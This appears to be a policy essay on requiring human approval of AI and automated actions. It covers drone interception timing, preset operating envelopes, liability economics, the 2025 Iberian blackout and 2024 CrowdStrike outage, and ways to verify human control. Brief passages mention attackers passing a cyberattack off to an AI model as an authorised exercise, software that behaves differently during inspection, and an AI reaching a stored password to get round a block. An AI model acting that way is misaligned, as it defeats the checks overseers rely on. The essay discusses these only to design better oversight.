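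| Threat | Distance | Speed | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-flying missile, when the ship's radar first sees it | 28 km | 300 m/s | 93 seconds |
| Supersonic missile, when the ship's radar first sees it | 28 km | 800 m/s | 35 seconds |
| Low-flying missile, at the edge of a ship's gun range | 1.5 km | 300 m/s | 5 seconds |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 10 km | 50 m/s | 200 seconds |
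| Jet-powered attack drone | 10 km | 100 m/s | 100 seconds |

A practised crew might have time to approve firing a long-range interceptor at the first missile, but a gun that fires in the last five seconds must already be in automatic mode. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, though automatic mode might not have saved the crew, because the ship's structure may also have blocked the gun's line of fire. Bases and towns near a front line can also have very little time. Residents of Sderot, in Israel, have about 15 seconds to reach shelter from a rocket fired from Gaza.

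A defender has a few minutes to respond to a single propeller-driven drone, but Russia sends many at once. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an analysis of military AI in Ukraine, describes the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures for how often the Octopus hits its target or attacks something else by mistake.

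Ukraine handles offensive targeting differently. Its Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 Russian targets a week, and people check them before anyone attacks. A team of analysts could share that work, which averages about one target every 50 seconds around the clock. Many targets, such as supply depots, will also still be there an hour later. The Cipher Brief nevertheless warns that tired analysts may approve targets without really checking them, and recommends limiting the number of priority alerts each person receives.

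### Thirty drones and one operator

Suppose 30 attack drones reach a base over the course of one minute, and a single operator needs six seconds to approve each interception. Even if every interceptor hits, the number of drones the operator can deal with in that minute is

$$\frac{60\ \text{seconds}}{6\ \text{seconds per approval}} = 10$$

The other 20 reach the base. An approval rule could still work if the base used three operators, each handling ten drones. Earlier warning would also help. Thirty approvals take 180 seconds and the attack lasts 60, so a single operator would need to start two minutes earlier. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 6 kilometres in that time, so a radar that detects the drones 6 kilometres further out could be enough.

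The attacker can respond by sending more drones. If 300 came in a minute, the base would need 30 operators or a 29-minute head start. The Cipher Brief puts the cheapest one-way attack drones at about 400 dollars each, so an attacker can probably add drones more cheaply than a defender can add trained operators.

Six seconds also leaves little time to check a target. The operator can see that something is moving at a drone's speed from the expected direction, but probably can't rule out a light aircraft that has lost its way. The operator might do better to spend 20 seconds on one decision for the whole group instead of approving each interception. That decision would set limits on what the system may attack, for example by allowing it to attack anything small, low and slow that crosses the eastern boundary during the next three minutes.

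### Authorising actions in advance

When approval takes too long, the usual substitute is an operating envelope, a set of limits within which the system may act without approval. An **interlock**, a device that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, can enforce these limits. At the base, a separate controller could cut power to the launchers when the three minutes ended or if an airliner's identification signal came from within 15 kilometres, though this would not protect an airliner whose transmitter had failed.

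Relay settings are limits set in advance, and regulators already enforce them. The US energy regulator FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved a rule requiring companies to set certain relays so that they detect every fault without limiting the power that lines can safely carry or interfering with operators. The danger of a bad setting was well known. In November 1965, an incorrectly set relay disconnected a heavily loaded line, other lines then overloaded, and nearly 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power.

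An interlock, like the pressure cut-off in a water network, must not fail along with the machine it restrains. NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2024), guidance on digital reactor controls, advises reviewers to check that the backup and the main system do not share a power supply, memory or communications link whose failure could disable both. Manual controls should connect downstream of any software that could block them if it failed, and safety commands should take priority over ordinary ones. The sensors need backups too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a reactor with four water-level sensors, arranged so that one faulty sensor does not shut the reactor down unnecessarily.

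Interlocks should also be simple. Under the NRC guidance, a company can rely on testing alone to rule out hidden design errors only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is practical only for very simple devices.

Burak Oktenli proposes something similar for military AI in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He wants a mechanism outside the AI to check whether each action is authorised, because an enemy who can manipulate the AI's inputs may cause it to treat a forbidden action as allowed. His example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers passed off their operation to an AI model as an authorised exercise. The model then did most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. Oktenli also warns that steps that each look harmless can together cause harm, so checking each step alone may miss the danger.

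Under his proposal, a system could move a sensor by itself but would need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. Before a high-stakes action, it would wait for a limited time and abort if no approval came. Aborting is sensible for a munition searching for a target, but an interceptor that aborted would let an incoming missile hit the base. Doing nothing is also unsafe for a reactor that needs to shut down. Designers therefore have to choose a default for each function, but neither firing nor aborting is a safe default for an interceptor whose target might be a missile or an airliner.

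An envelope preserves much of the human judgment about goals and acceptable risks. Commanders or engineers can choose the area, the types of target and the time limit, and can consult lawyers or run simulations that nobody would have time for during an attack. But they give up judgment about the particular case. The person who wrote the base's rule may not have known that a hospital would start delivering blood by drone that evening. A supervisor who knows about the delivery could change the limits, but only if there is time before the drone crosses the boundary.

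Short authorisations reduce this problem because people have to reconsider the limits more often. A review after each action can also reveal bad limits. Rules such as NERC's *Standard PRC-004-3* require owners of grid equipment to look for incorrect relay operations. A base could review every interception the next morning, though that would be too late for the hospital's drone.

### Whether faster rivals force everyone to automate

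If one army waits for human decisions and its enemy doesn't, the enemy may act several times before the first army responds. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that requiring a human decision can then put an army at a structural disadvantage. Each government may automate because it fears the other will, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge.

The argument is strongest for cyber defence. According to an industry tracker that The Cipher Brief cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. If a person has to review every repair that an AI writes, attackers may exploit the flaw before it is fixed. The author finds the case for automating lethal decisions much harder, and says only that rivals "may not accept" human limits, without giving an example of a rival that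 has stopped using people to choose bombing targets.

Faster decisions help only when a few seconds affect the result. Seconds matter a great deal when defending against an incoming missile, but hardly at all when an army is deciding whether to bomb a bridge that will still be there tomorrow. Faster approval also gains an army little if it has more targets than munitions.

Automating to keep up also increases the risk of the runaway exchange that supporters of a treaty fear. A harmless spiral of this kind occurred on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers used software to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the other at about 0.998 times its rival's. Either rule could have worked by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent each round, and it passed 23 million dollars before anyone stepped in.

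Suppose two armies have systems that automatically fire two missiles at the enemy's launchers for every missile they detect. A false alarm causes one side to fire once. The other side fires two, the first replies with four, and the tenth reply is 1,024 missiles. If each reply took ten seconds, the exchange would reach that point in less than two minutes. Real armies would run out of missiles long before then, and flaws in their sensors might interrupt the exchange. But a commander would have very little time to work out that the first shot was a mistake.

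An interceptor that destroys a drone over its own base does not add to this exchange, because it fires nothing at the other side. A government can so match a rival's speed in defending a site without automating its decisions about whom to attack. The US directive makes a similar distinction by exempting supervised defence of bases and ships from senior review. The Cipher Brief also recommends supervised automation against mass attacks, but would keep people as "the real bottleneck" for slower decisions with greater political or ethical weight. Oktenli opposes slowing every system to human speed, but would also require a person to authorise strikes that risk irreversible harm.

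Defending a site can still kill the wrong people, as the Patriot crew's mistake in Kuwait showed. An envelope for air defence should therefore distinguish aircraft that may have people on board from missiles and small drones, and require a person to approve any attack on such aircraft whenever there is time. It should also stop interceptors from crossing a border in pursuit, since the other side's system might classify them as an attack.

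The distinction between defence and attack is least clear for a mobile rocket launcher that has just fired and may fire again. Destroying it would protect the base but would mean attacking a target in enemy territory, perhaps beside houses. The launcher may drive away within minutes. If it is likely to stay for three, the missile takes one minute to reach it, and an operator needs 40 seconds to check the surroundings and decide, the operator has time to approve the strike with 80 seconds to spare.

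## Whether the harm can be contained, repaired and paid for

Some errors will get past both supervisors and preset limits. A government can rely on compensation for those errors only if the damage stays small enough for someone to repair and pay for. Economists have worked out in some detail when the prospect of paying makes a firm careful.

### When the prospect of paying is enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that help to decide whether liability works better than safety regulation, under which the state requires precautions beforehand.

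Liability lets a firm choose its own precautions, which works best if the firm understands the risk better than a regulator does. Liability is weaker if the firm could not pay for the harm, since a firm cannot lose more than it owns. It is also weaker if victims would not sue, which may happen when the harm is spread thinly over many people or is hard to trace to its source.

The last factor is administrative cost. Liability costs nothing to run until an accident happens, whereas inspectors have to visit careful firms too. But each claim is expensive. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

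Shavell concluded that liability suits most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. The Air Canada chatbot case is an ordinary one. The airline knew its own fare policy and could easily pay, and Moffatt could sue cheaply in a small-claims tribunal. The only argument against liability in this case is the cost of a long process over a small sum.

The kind of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than a court considers proper. Shavell points out that a careful firm pays nothing under a negligence rule, so it has too little reason to do less of the risky activity. For example, a water company that supervised its AI properly would have no legal reason to consider whether it needed the AI.

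*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that governments need stronger liability because rules made in advance will miss some of AI's harms. It discusses proposals to presume that an AI system was defective unless its developer or user can show otherwise. This presumption would help victims who cannot inspect the software, but it would do less to prevent unforeseen harms, since a firm cannot take a specific precaution against a harm it cannot foresee. Strict liability would still give the firm a reason to deploy less.

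### A $2 billion failure and a hundred small floods

Suppose a company sells software that controls water pressure, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the software causes a $2 billion failure. The average cost is

$$\$2\ \text{billion} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \$2\ \text{million a year}$$

A precaution that prevents the failure costs $1 million a year, which is less than the expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But the company has only $300 million in assets. If the failure happened, the company would pay $300 million and go bankrupt. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure each year, its expected payment is only $300,000 a year, so it saves money by skipping the precaution.

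Suppose instead that the software causes 100 small floods a year, each costing $20,000, and that the same precaution would prevent them. The average cost is the same, but the company can pay every claim. These figures are illustrative.

| | One rare failure | Many small floods |
|---|---|---|
| Harm each time | $2 billion | $20,000 |
| Frequency | Once in 1,000 years | 100 a year |
| Average harm per year | $2 million | $2 million |
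| What the company expects to pay per year | $300,000 | $2 million |
| Does it buy the $1 million precaution? | No | Yes |

The threat of paying for the rare failure would make the precaution worthwhile only if the company had more than $1 billion in assets. Liability can also fail to deter small harms. If only one flooded household in four made a claim, the company would pay $500,000 a year and skip the precaution. Courts could correct this by awarding each claimant four times the loss, as Shavell's analysis suggests. Larger awards would make no difference for the $2 billion failure, because the company could not pay even the ordinary award.

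In a real case, the yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would be the least certain number, but the precaution is worth its cost as long as that chance is above 1 in 2,000.

A government could require the company to insure against the full $2 billion. An insurer would charge at least $2 million a year on average, but much less if the company took the precaution, so it probably would. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the premium spreads the expected loss over time, but that the law has to make insurance compulsory because the company gains nothing by covering losses it would never have to pay. The paper cites strong evidence from environmental cases that firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm they might cause.

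Insurance encourages a company to take precautions only if the insurer can estimate the risk and check that the company takes them. Otherwise, full cover removes any reason the company had to be careful. Since 1957, a United States law has required owners of large nuclear reactors to carry accident cover, while also limiting their total liability. The government still regulates the reactors closely.

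### Using liability and rules together

Shavell also put the comparison into a mathematical model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm spends *x* on care and causes an accident with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as it spends more. The accident does harm *h*, the victims sue with probability *q*, and the firm has assets *y*. Society and the firm each want to keep a different total low:

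$$\underbrace{x + p(x)\,h}_{\text{cost to society}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h,\,y)}_{\text{cost to the firm}}$$

A firm takes too little care if victims might not sue or the harm exceeds its assets. Regulation is also imperfect, because the regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could do and so sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

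Using both regulation and liability reduces both problems. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. For example, a country might require a pressure cut-off at every waterworks and rely on liability to give a utility that supplies a hospital a reason to install a second one. In 1990 Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion by starting from firms' uncertainty about how much care a court will demand.

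Combining a regulatory standard with liability stops helping when lawsuits are very unlikely or the firm's assets are tiny compared with the harm. No firm then does more than the standard requires, so the regulator should set the standard as strictly as it would without liability. The $2 billion failure is close to this case. The model also assumes that firms obey the standard. It treats care only as money spent, so it cannot show whether a firm should spend that money on a human approver or a better valve.

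### Cascades and shared faults

Some failures are too large to pay for because they spread. In a **cascade**, the parts of a tightly coupled network depend so closely on their neighbours that one failure can cause the next before anyone isolates it. Other failures, which engineers call **correlated failures**, are large because many sites have the same fault and fail together without affecting one another.

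Suppose 1,000 utilities each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million, and the AI's maker has to pay for the damage. If the failures are independent, about ten utilities have one in a typical year, and almost never more than twenty, so the maker pays about $10 million. If all the utilities run the same model and one flaw makes them fail together, the maker still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century.

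A maker with $300 million in assets can pay for the damage if its system fails at ten utilities, but not if it fails at every utility. Repairs are also harder when every utility is affected, because none can spare crews to help the others. Insurers would struggle to cover the losses because they rely on most customers not claiming in the same year.

Two recent failures show these patterns at full scale. No autonomous AI decision caused either one.

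### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Rising voltage drove the cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Grid operators hold voltage down partly by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it only in proportion to the electricity they produced. When large plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts shortly after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage climbed.

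ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, describes what followed. At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces a second later. Each loss removed plants that had been holding the voltage down, which triggered the next loss. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

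Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It was meant for a shortage of generation, and cutting off customers does not lower excessive voltage.

Operators had shunt reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. But Spanish operators switch them by hand, and they had disconnected some during earlier dips in voltage. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Some automatic equipment was also slow, because its designers build in delays to avoid needless switching (Bialek, 2026). According to Power Magazine, the investigators recommended automatic control of the reactors. Enlit, an energy industry outlet, reports a milder recommendation to analyse the problem and consider a common European approach.

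A control that required human action was therefore too slow, but automatic devices also caused some of the damage. At some plants, protective equipment disconnected generators at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or did so instantly, when a short delay might have let the voltage spike pass. Inspectors would have had to find those settings beforehand, because better approval procedures would not have corrected them in time.

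Engineers had restored the whole grid by the next morning, but some of the harm was permanent. Three members of a family in Galicia died from the fumes of a generator they were using at home.

Compensation is harder than repair because the blackout had so many causes that a shopkeeper whose frozen food spoiled would struggle to prove whose failure caused the loss. ENTSO-E explicitly left liability to the national authorities. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, maintained that enough plants were connected to control the voltage. The investigators found that some conventional plants had not given the required support, but that Spanish rules attached no financial consequences to this.

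### The CrowdStrike outage of 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a file to help the software detect new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required the software to check 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the twenty-first, Windows crashed. Tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the last field. The product uses AI to detect threats, but the faulty file was separate from that AI.

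CrowdStrike's faulty file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by companies that run critical services (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*). CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. About 99 per cent were online again ten days later.

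CrowdStrike now tests each such file on a small group of machines, then releases it in stages so that the company can withdraw a bad file early. Customers can also choose when to install each file. The same practice would suit a new version of an AI that runs pumps in hundreds of cities. This ex ante rule limits correlated failure without requiring anyone to approve the AI's individual actions. It would not catch a flaw that stays hidden until an unusual event, such as a heatwave, reaches every city at once.

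The lawsuits show that victims can go unpaid even when the injurer is rich. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer argued that it owed less than $10 million (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024). In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta, which had cancelled 7,000 flights, to try to prove gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). In March 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence.

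Airline passengers had less success. A federal court dismissed their class action against CrowdStrike because federal airline law overrode their state-law claims, according to a company announcement, Business Wire's *U.S. District Court Dismisses Class Action Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The passengers appealed.

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its annual report, lists about $178 million in expenses from the outage over two financial years, after insurance. The company's settlement offers to customers were small enough for insurance to cover entirely. By comparison, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion in direct losses.

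CrowdStrike could probably have paid Delta's whole claim, but it relied on a cap on damages in their contract. The passengers lost their case because of a law about something else. A utility that expects to recover its losses from an AI supplier would need to check for both problems before signing a contract.

### Why liability does little in war

Paying compensation to a family does not undo a death. Governments do put a monetary value on preventing one, and the US Department of Transportation uses a figure of more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. That figure helps officials decide how much to spend on prevention.

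Irreversible harm also strengthens the case for waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that someone who may learn more later should demand a larger benefit before doing something permanent. An officer who delays bombing a suspected weapons store can check the target again tomorrow. The argument doesn't favor waiting when a crew is defending a base from an incoming missile, because deaths at the base would be permanent too.

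Victims of war seldom have anyone they can sue. American law allows many claims against the federal government, but not those that arise abroad or from the combat activities of its armed forces in wartime. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, a military supplier is also generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about.

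Governments also legally owe no compensation for many civilian deaths, because an attack on a military target can be lawful even if it kills civilians. They may offer money after a mistake without admitting liability. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a militant. The Pentagon admitted the mistake and offered condolence payments, but disciplined nobody. Because people chose the target, the strike is evidence about accountability rather than autonomous weapons.

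Shavell's other factors give little reason to rely on liability here. Armed forces know more about their weapons than any outside regulator does. In civilian life that would favour liability, but it creates little pressure when nobody can sue. A rich state can afford compensation, but the money comes from taxpayers rather than the officials who chose the weapon. With *q* close to zero, preventing harm depends almost entirely on rules that apply before an attack. Courts-martial, elections and pressure from allies can also help, though they depend heavily on information that the armed forces control.

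### What a rare disaster justifies

Governments have a strong reason to prevent a disaster that nobody could repair or pay for, but that alone doesn't justify requiring a person to approve each of the machine's actions. In the example of the $2 billion failure, suppose a utility could spend $400,000 a year on a round-the-clock reviewer who would stop 40 per cent of the dangerous commands, or $200,000 a year on an independent cut-off that would stop 99 per cent.

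| Safeguard | Cost per year | Average harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Cut-off alone | $200,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Reviewer added to the cut-off | A further $400,000 | A further $8,000 |

The reviewer is worth hiring if the utility has no better safeguard, but adds almost nothing to a good cut-off. If the designers foresaw only half of the ways the failure could happen, however, the cut-off would leave about $1.01 million of expected harm a year. The reviewer would prevent about $404,000 of that, which is roughly what the reviewer costs. Human approval is therefore most valuable against dangers that nobody has built a device to stop, as long as the reviewer can recognise them.

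Sometimes the best way to prevent a disaster is to stop relying on a person. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train driver in Los Angeles who had been sending text messages passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board had called since 1970 for equipment that stops trains automatically, and later counted more than 300 deaths in accidents that the equipment could have prevented. Within weeks of the crash, Congress made it compulsory on many main lines. Like an approval requirement, that law applies before any harm occurs, but it requires automation.

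A device that stops trains, like the relays that protect power grids, is weak evidence for trusting a more versatile AI. But anyone who wants to delay automation should also count the accidents that happen under human control in the meantime. If staff running the pumps by hand would cause the $2 billion failure once in 500 years and an AI would cause it once in 1,000, each year of delay costs $2 million on average. The utility may have decades of records to estimate the first rate from, but it has very little evidence about the second when the AI is new.

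## Whether anyone can check that the rule is kept

A law requiring a person to approve an AI's commands achieves little if nobody can tell whether operators obey it. Two drones can look identical even though only one waits for an operator's approval, and a technician may need only minutes to change the software setting that controls this. It is just as hard to tell from the outside whether a pump controller waits for approval.

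Software can also behave differently during an inspection. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution until the test ended. The cars had passed laboratory tests for years, and researchers helped expose the deception by measuring exhaust on the road.

### Proof of a button and proof of judgment

An inspector can easily confirm that a machine has an approval button and waits for someone to press it. Showing that operators use judgment when deciding whether to press it is much harder, because reviewers can learn this only from what operators do over many decisions. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a 2020 paper, makes a similar distinction between human control built into a weapon's design and control as a "finger on the button". Reviewers can examine a design before anyone uses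 it.

Suppose a waterworks operator approves 400 commands in a shift, each within two seconds, and refuses none. The records would show perfect compliance with an approval rule, but they would also suggest that the operator wasn't reading the commands.

### What an inspector can test at a waterworks

An inspector first needs to know that nobody has rewritten the logs. A **hash** is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes of an AI agent's recommendation, the human approval, the command and the result somewhere the agent cannot alter. The inspector could confirm that the approval came before the command and that nobody edited either record later. The hashes protect only what the system recorded, so the inspector should also compare the log with the pumps' own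 data. If a pump changed speed and the log has no matching command, the log is incomplete.

Refusal rates are harder to interpret. If earlier trials showed that 2 per cent of the AI's commands are wrong, an operator who approves all 8,000 commands over twenty shifts has probably let through about 160 mistakes. If nobody knows the AI's error rate, the same record could mean the AI makes very few mistakes. The operator's record on test errors is better evidence, and a regulator shouldn't simply set a minimum refusal rate, because managers could meet it by telling staff to reject a few commands at random.

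Response times can show that a person had no time to think before approving an action, but a slow approval doesn't prove that they thought about it. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for AI that defends computer networks, counts a dashboard as oversight only if a qualified person can "both understand and override the action" within a set time. An inspector could test this by triggering a fault in a simulator and timing how long the night shift takes to respond.

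Staff also need to show that they can run the plant with the AI switched off. Skills can fade quickly. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of four Polish medical centres where doctors began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After its introduction, the share of examinations without AI in which they found a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so other factors may have contributed. Bauer also argues that as an AI improves, people must handle a larger share of the work to keep their skills, because they learn only from its failures. A simulator can avoid this by creating failures to practise on.

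Drills should be unannounced, or managers will put their best crew on duty. A single drill can still mislead. If the staff on 40 per cent of shifts cannot run the plant by hand, the chance that three randomly timed drills all happen to test capable crews is

$$0.6^3 \approx 0.22$$

The inspector would miss the problem about one time in five.

The most reliable check is whether the system blocks commands that the AI has no permission to send. For example, a separate controller might reject any order from the AI's account to close the valve that supplies a whole district. An inspector can test this by sending that order from the AI's account on a test copy of the system. The inspector should repeat the test after every major update and look for ways around the block, such as an engineer's password stored where the AI can read it.

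### How much a supplier can promise to pay

Inspectors visit only occasionally, so a buyer may want other evidence that a supplier's staff can take over when its AI fails. A supplier with capable staff could promise a large payment if they don't rescue the system. A supplier without them would find that promise too expensive, so the promise would help buyers tell the two apart. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer models how large a payment courts would enforce. The model uses five quantities:

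- *v* is the buyer's loss from a failure;
- *L* is the payment the supplier promises;
- *θ* is the chance that the buyer can prove a failure that has happened;
- *m* is the largest multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce;
- *ℓ* is the money the supplier can raise, including insurance, divided by *v*.

The buyer receives *L* only if it can prove the failure. To cover the loss on average, *θL* must be at least *v*, so *L* must be at least *v*/*θ*. But *L* cannot usefully exceed what a court will enforce or what the supplier can pay. Dividing everything by *v* gives the condition for a useful promise:

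$$\frac{1}{\theta} \le \min(m,\ \ell)$$

If a failure would cost the buyer $1 million and the buyer could prove it half the time, the supplier would have to promise to pay at least $2 million when a failure is proven. That promise would not work if courts enforced only the actual loss. Failure is also harder to prove if the buyer checks the work with an AI related to the supplier's, because both may make the same mistakes.

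The next step concerns the courts. Since 2015, English courts have enforced a contractual penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they would accept keeping capable human backup as such an interest, but only in cases where a promise of the expected size would be useful. Call the share of those cases *F*(*m*). In them, courts enforce 1 + *λ* times the loss, where *λ* is the extra amount they allow. In the rest, they enforce only the loss. The average is therefore

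$$m_{\text{next}} = \big(1 - F(m)\big) \times 1 + F(m)\,(1 + \lambda) = 1 + \lambda F(m)$$

Bauer sets *λ* at 3 for England. If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, promises work in about 46 per cent of cases and the average is 2.38, so expectations rise until they reach 4. If people expect 1.5 times the loss, which is below the turning point of 1.77, promises work in only about 1 per cent of cases, the average is 1.03, and expectations fall to 1.

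The main result is that the same law and technology can lead to either of two ceilings, and promises can show which suppliers have capable staff only at the high one. A loss of insurance can push a market from the high ceiling to the low one. Some insurers began excluding generative AI from their policies in January 2026. If such exclusions cut *ℓ* to 1.5, promises would stop working in most cases and courts would see little reason to enforce large ones. In Bauer's example, expectations fall below the turning point after three rounds of adjustment and don't recover when the insurers return.

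A computer has checked the proofs behind the core of this argument, so the doubts are about its assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest. If courts refused to recognise it, *λ* would be zero and only the low ceiling would remain. The English value of 3 comes from one dispute over a default interest rate. The other figures describe legal work, audits, software projects and radiology, where mistakes can be hard to prove. A burst water main is easier to prove, so a smaller promise might be enough.

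Suppliers can also avoid the penalty rule if the utility pays a bonus for each unannounced drill their staff pass, instead of demanding a penalty when they fail. Bauer accepts that such contracts limit the harm from a low ceiling. For the largest disasters, the supplier's wealth limits what it can pay more than the courts do. A company with $300 million in assets could cover only 15% of a $2 billion loss (*ℓ* = 0.15), so no promise it made could meet the condition, and regulators would still have to test its staff themselves.

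### Sealed records of each attack

For weapons, two physicists proposed checking human control after an attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, argued that armed forces would never let foreign inspectors read their weapons' software. Even if they did, they could install a different version after the inspectors left. The physicists' alternative has four steps:

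1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the order to attack. The weapon records when it fired.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores a hash of each record with the time. The state keeps the records.
3. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes, which reveal nothing useful to an enemy.
4. The organisation later asks for the records of certain attacks. It checks that they match the hashes and that the order came before the shot.

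Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that the organisation checking compliance wait months before requesting the record of an attack, so that disclosure no longer affects the fighting. It could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those in which a reaction was too fast for a person.

This answers much of the secrecy objection, but a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it. A state might stage an operator's approval, or leave the boxes off some of its drones. Even a genuine video of a hand pressing a button is little evidence that the person understood the target. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study how states might cheat.

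The scheme was also designed for a treaty under which a person orders nearly every attack. The ICRC's proposal would let some weapons choose targets within limits, so the sealed records would also need to include the commander's limits on area, duration and target types.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that might let states prove in advance that their drones require a human in the loop. A rival would still have to make sure that no second computer on board could fire the weapon.

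Some evidence doesn't depend on the attacker's cooperation. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests looking at how fast drones react, how many attack together, and what investigators find in the wreckage. A drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated autonomously. Kallenborn also treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, but it is weaker evidence for older designs that home in on radar signals. Encryption and self-destruct devices can defeat such analysis. A 2021 UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted retreating soldiers in Libya, and the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied it. Sealed records could have helped settle the dispute.

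### What inspectors could count under New START

The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile while covers hid their design. If the host said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check the claim with a neutron detector. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that secrecy kept these measurements simple, and that inspectors mostly checked that the detectors worked and did little testing for tampered software.

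Simple measurements were useful because the treaty limited the number of warheads, and inspectors could count warheads without learning how they worked. A rule about human approval concerns the weapon's software, which armed forces especially want to hide. A rival can more easily check physical limits, such as a small fuel tank that keeps a drone from flying far. A ban on all armed drones would also be easier to verify, but Altmann counts around 40 countries that already have armed uncrewed aircraft.

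Inspections also need both governments' continued consent. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

Many arms agreements include no way to check compliance. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, studied 128 treaties and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. States can still obey a rule when nobody verifies compliance, and Gubrud and Altmann give the ban on blinding lasers as an example. But autonomous weapons may offer a much larger military advantage than blinding lasers, so states would have more reason to cheat.

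Secrecy also weakens monitoring after deployment. When a water main bursts, residents can see the damage and a regulator can demand the logs, but after a mistaken air strike, the force that carried it out usually holds the most important records. Outsiders still cannot tell, for example, what the person who approved the Minab school strike had seen. An army may learn from its own logs, but the public cannot check whether it did. Governments can't avoid the secrecy problem by replacing approval rules with monitoring, because both depend on independent people who are allowed to see the evidence.

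### Who can inspect from inside

In the United States, the Pentagon's operational test office comes closest to that role. Congress created it in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Its staff can see results that a foreign inspector would not.

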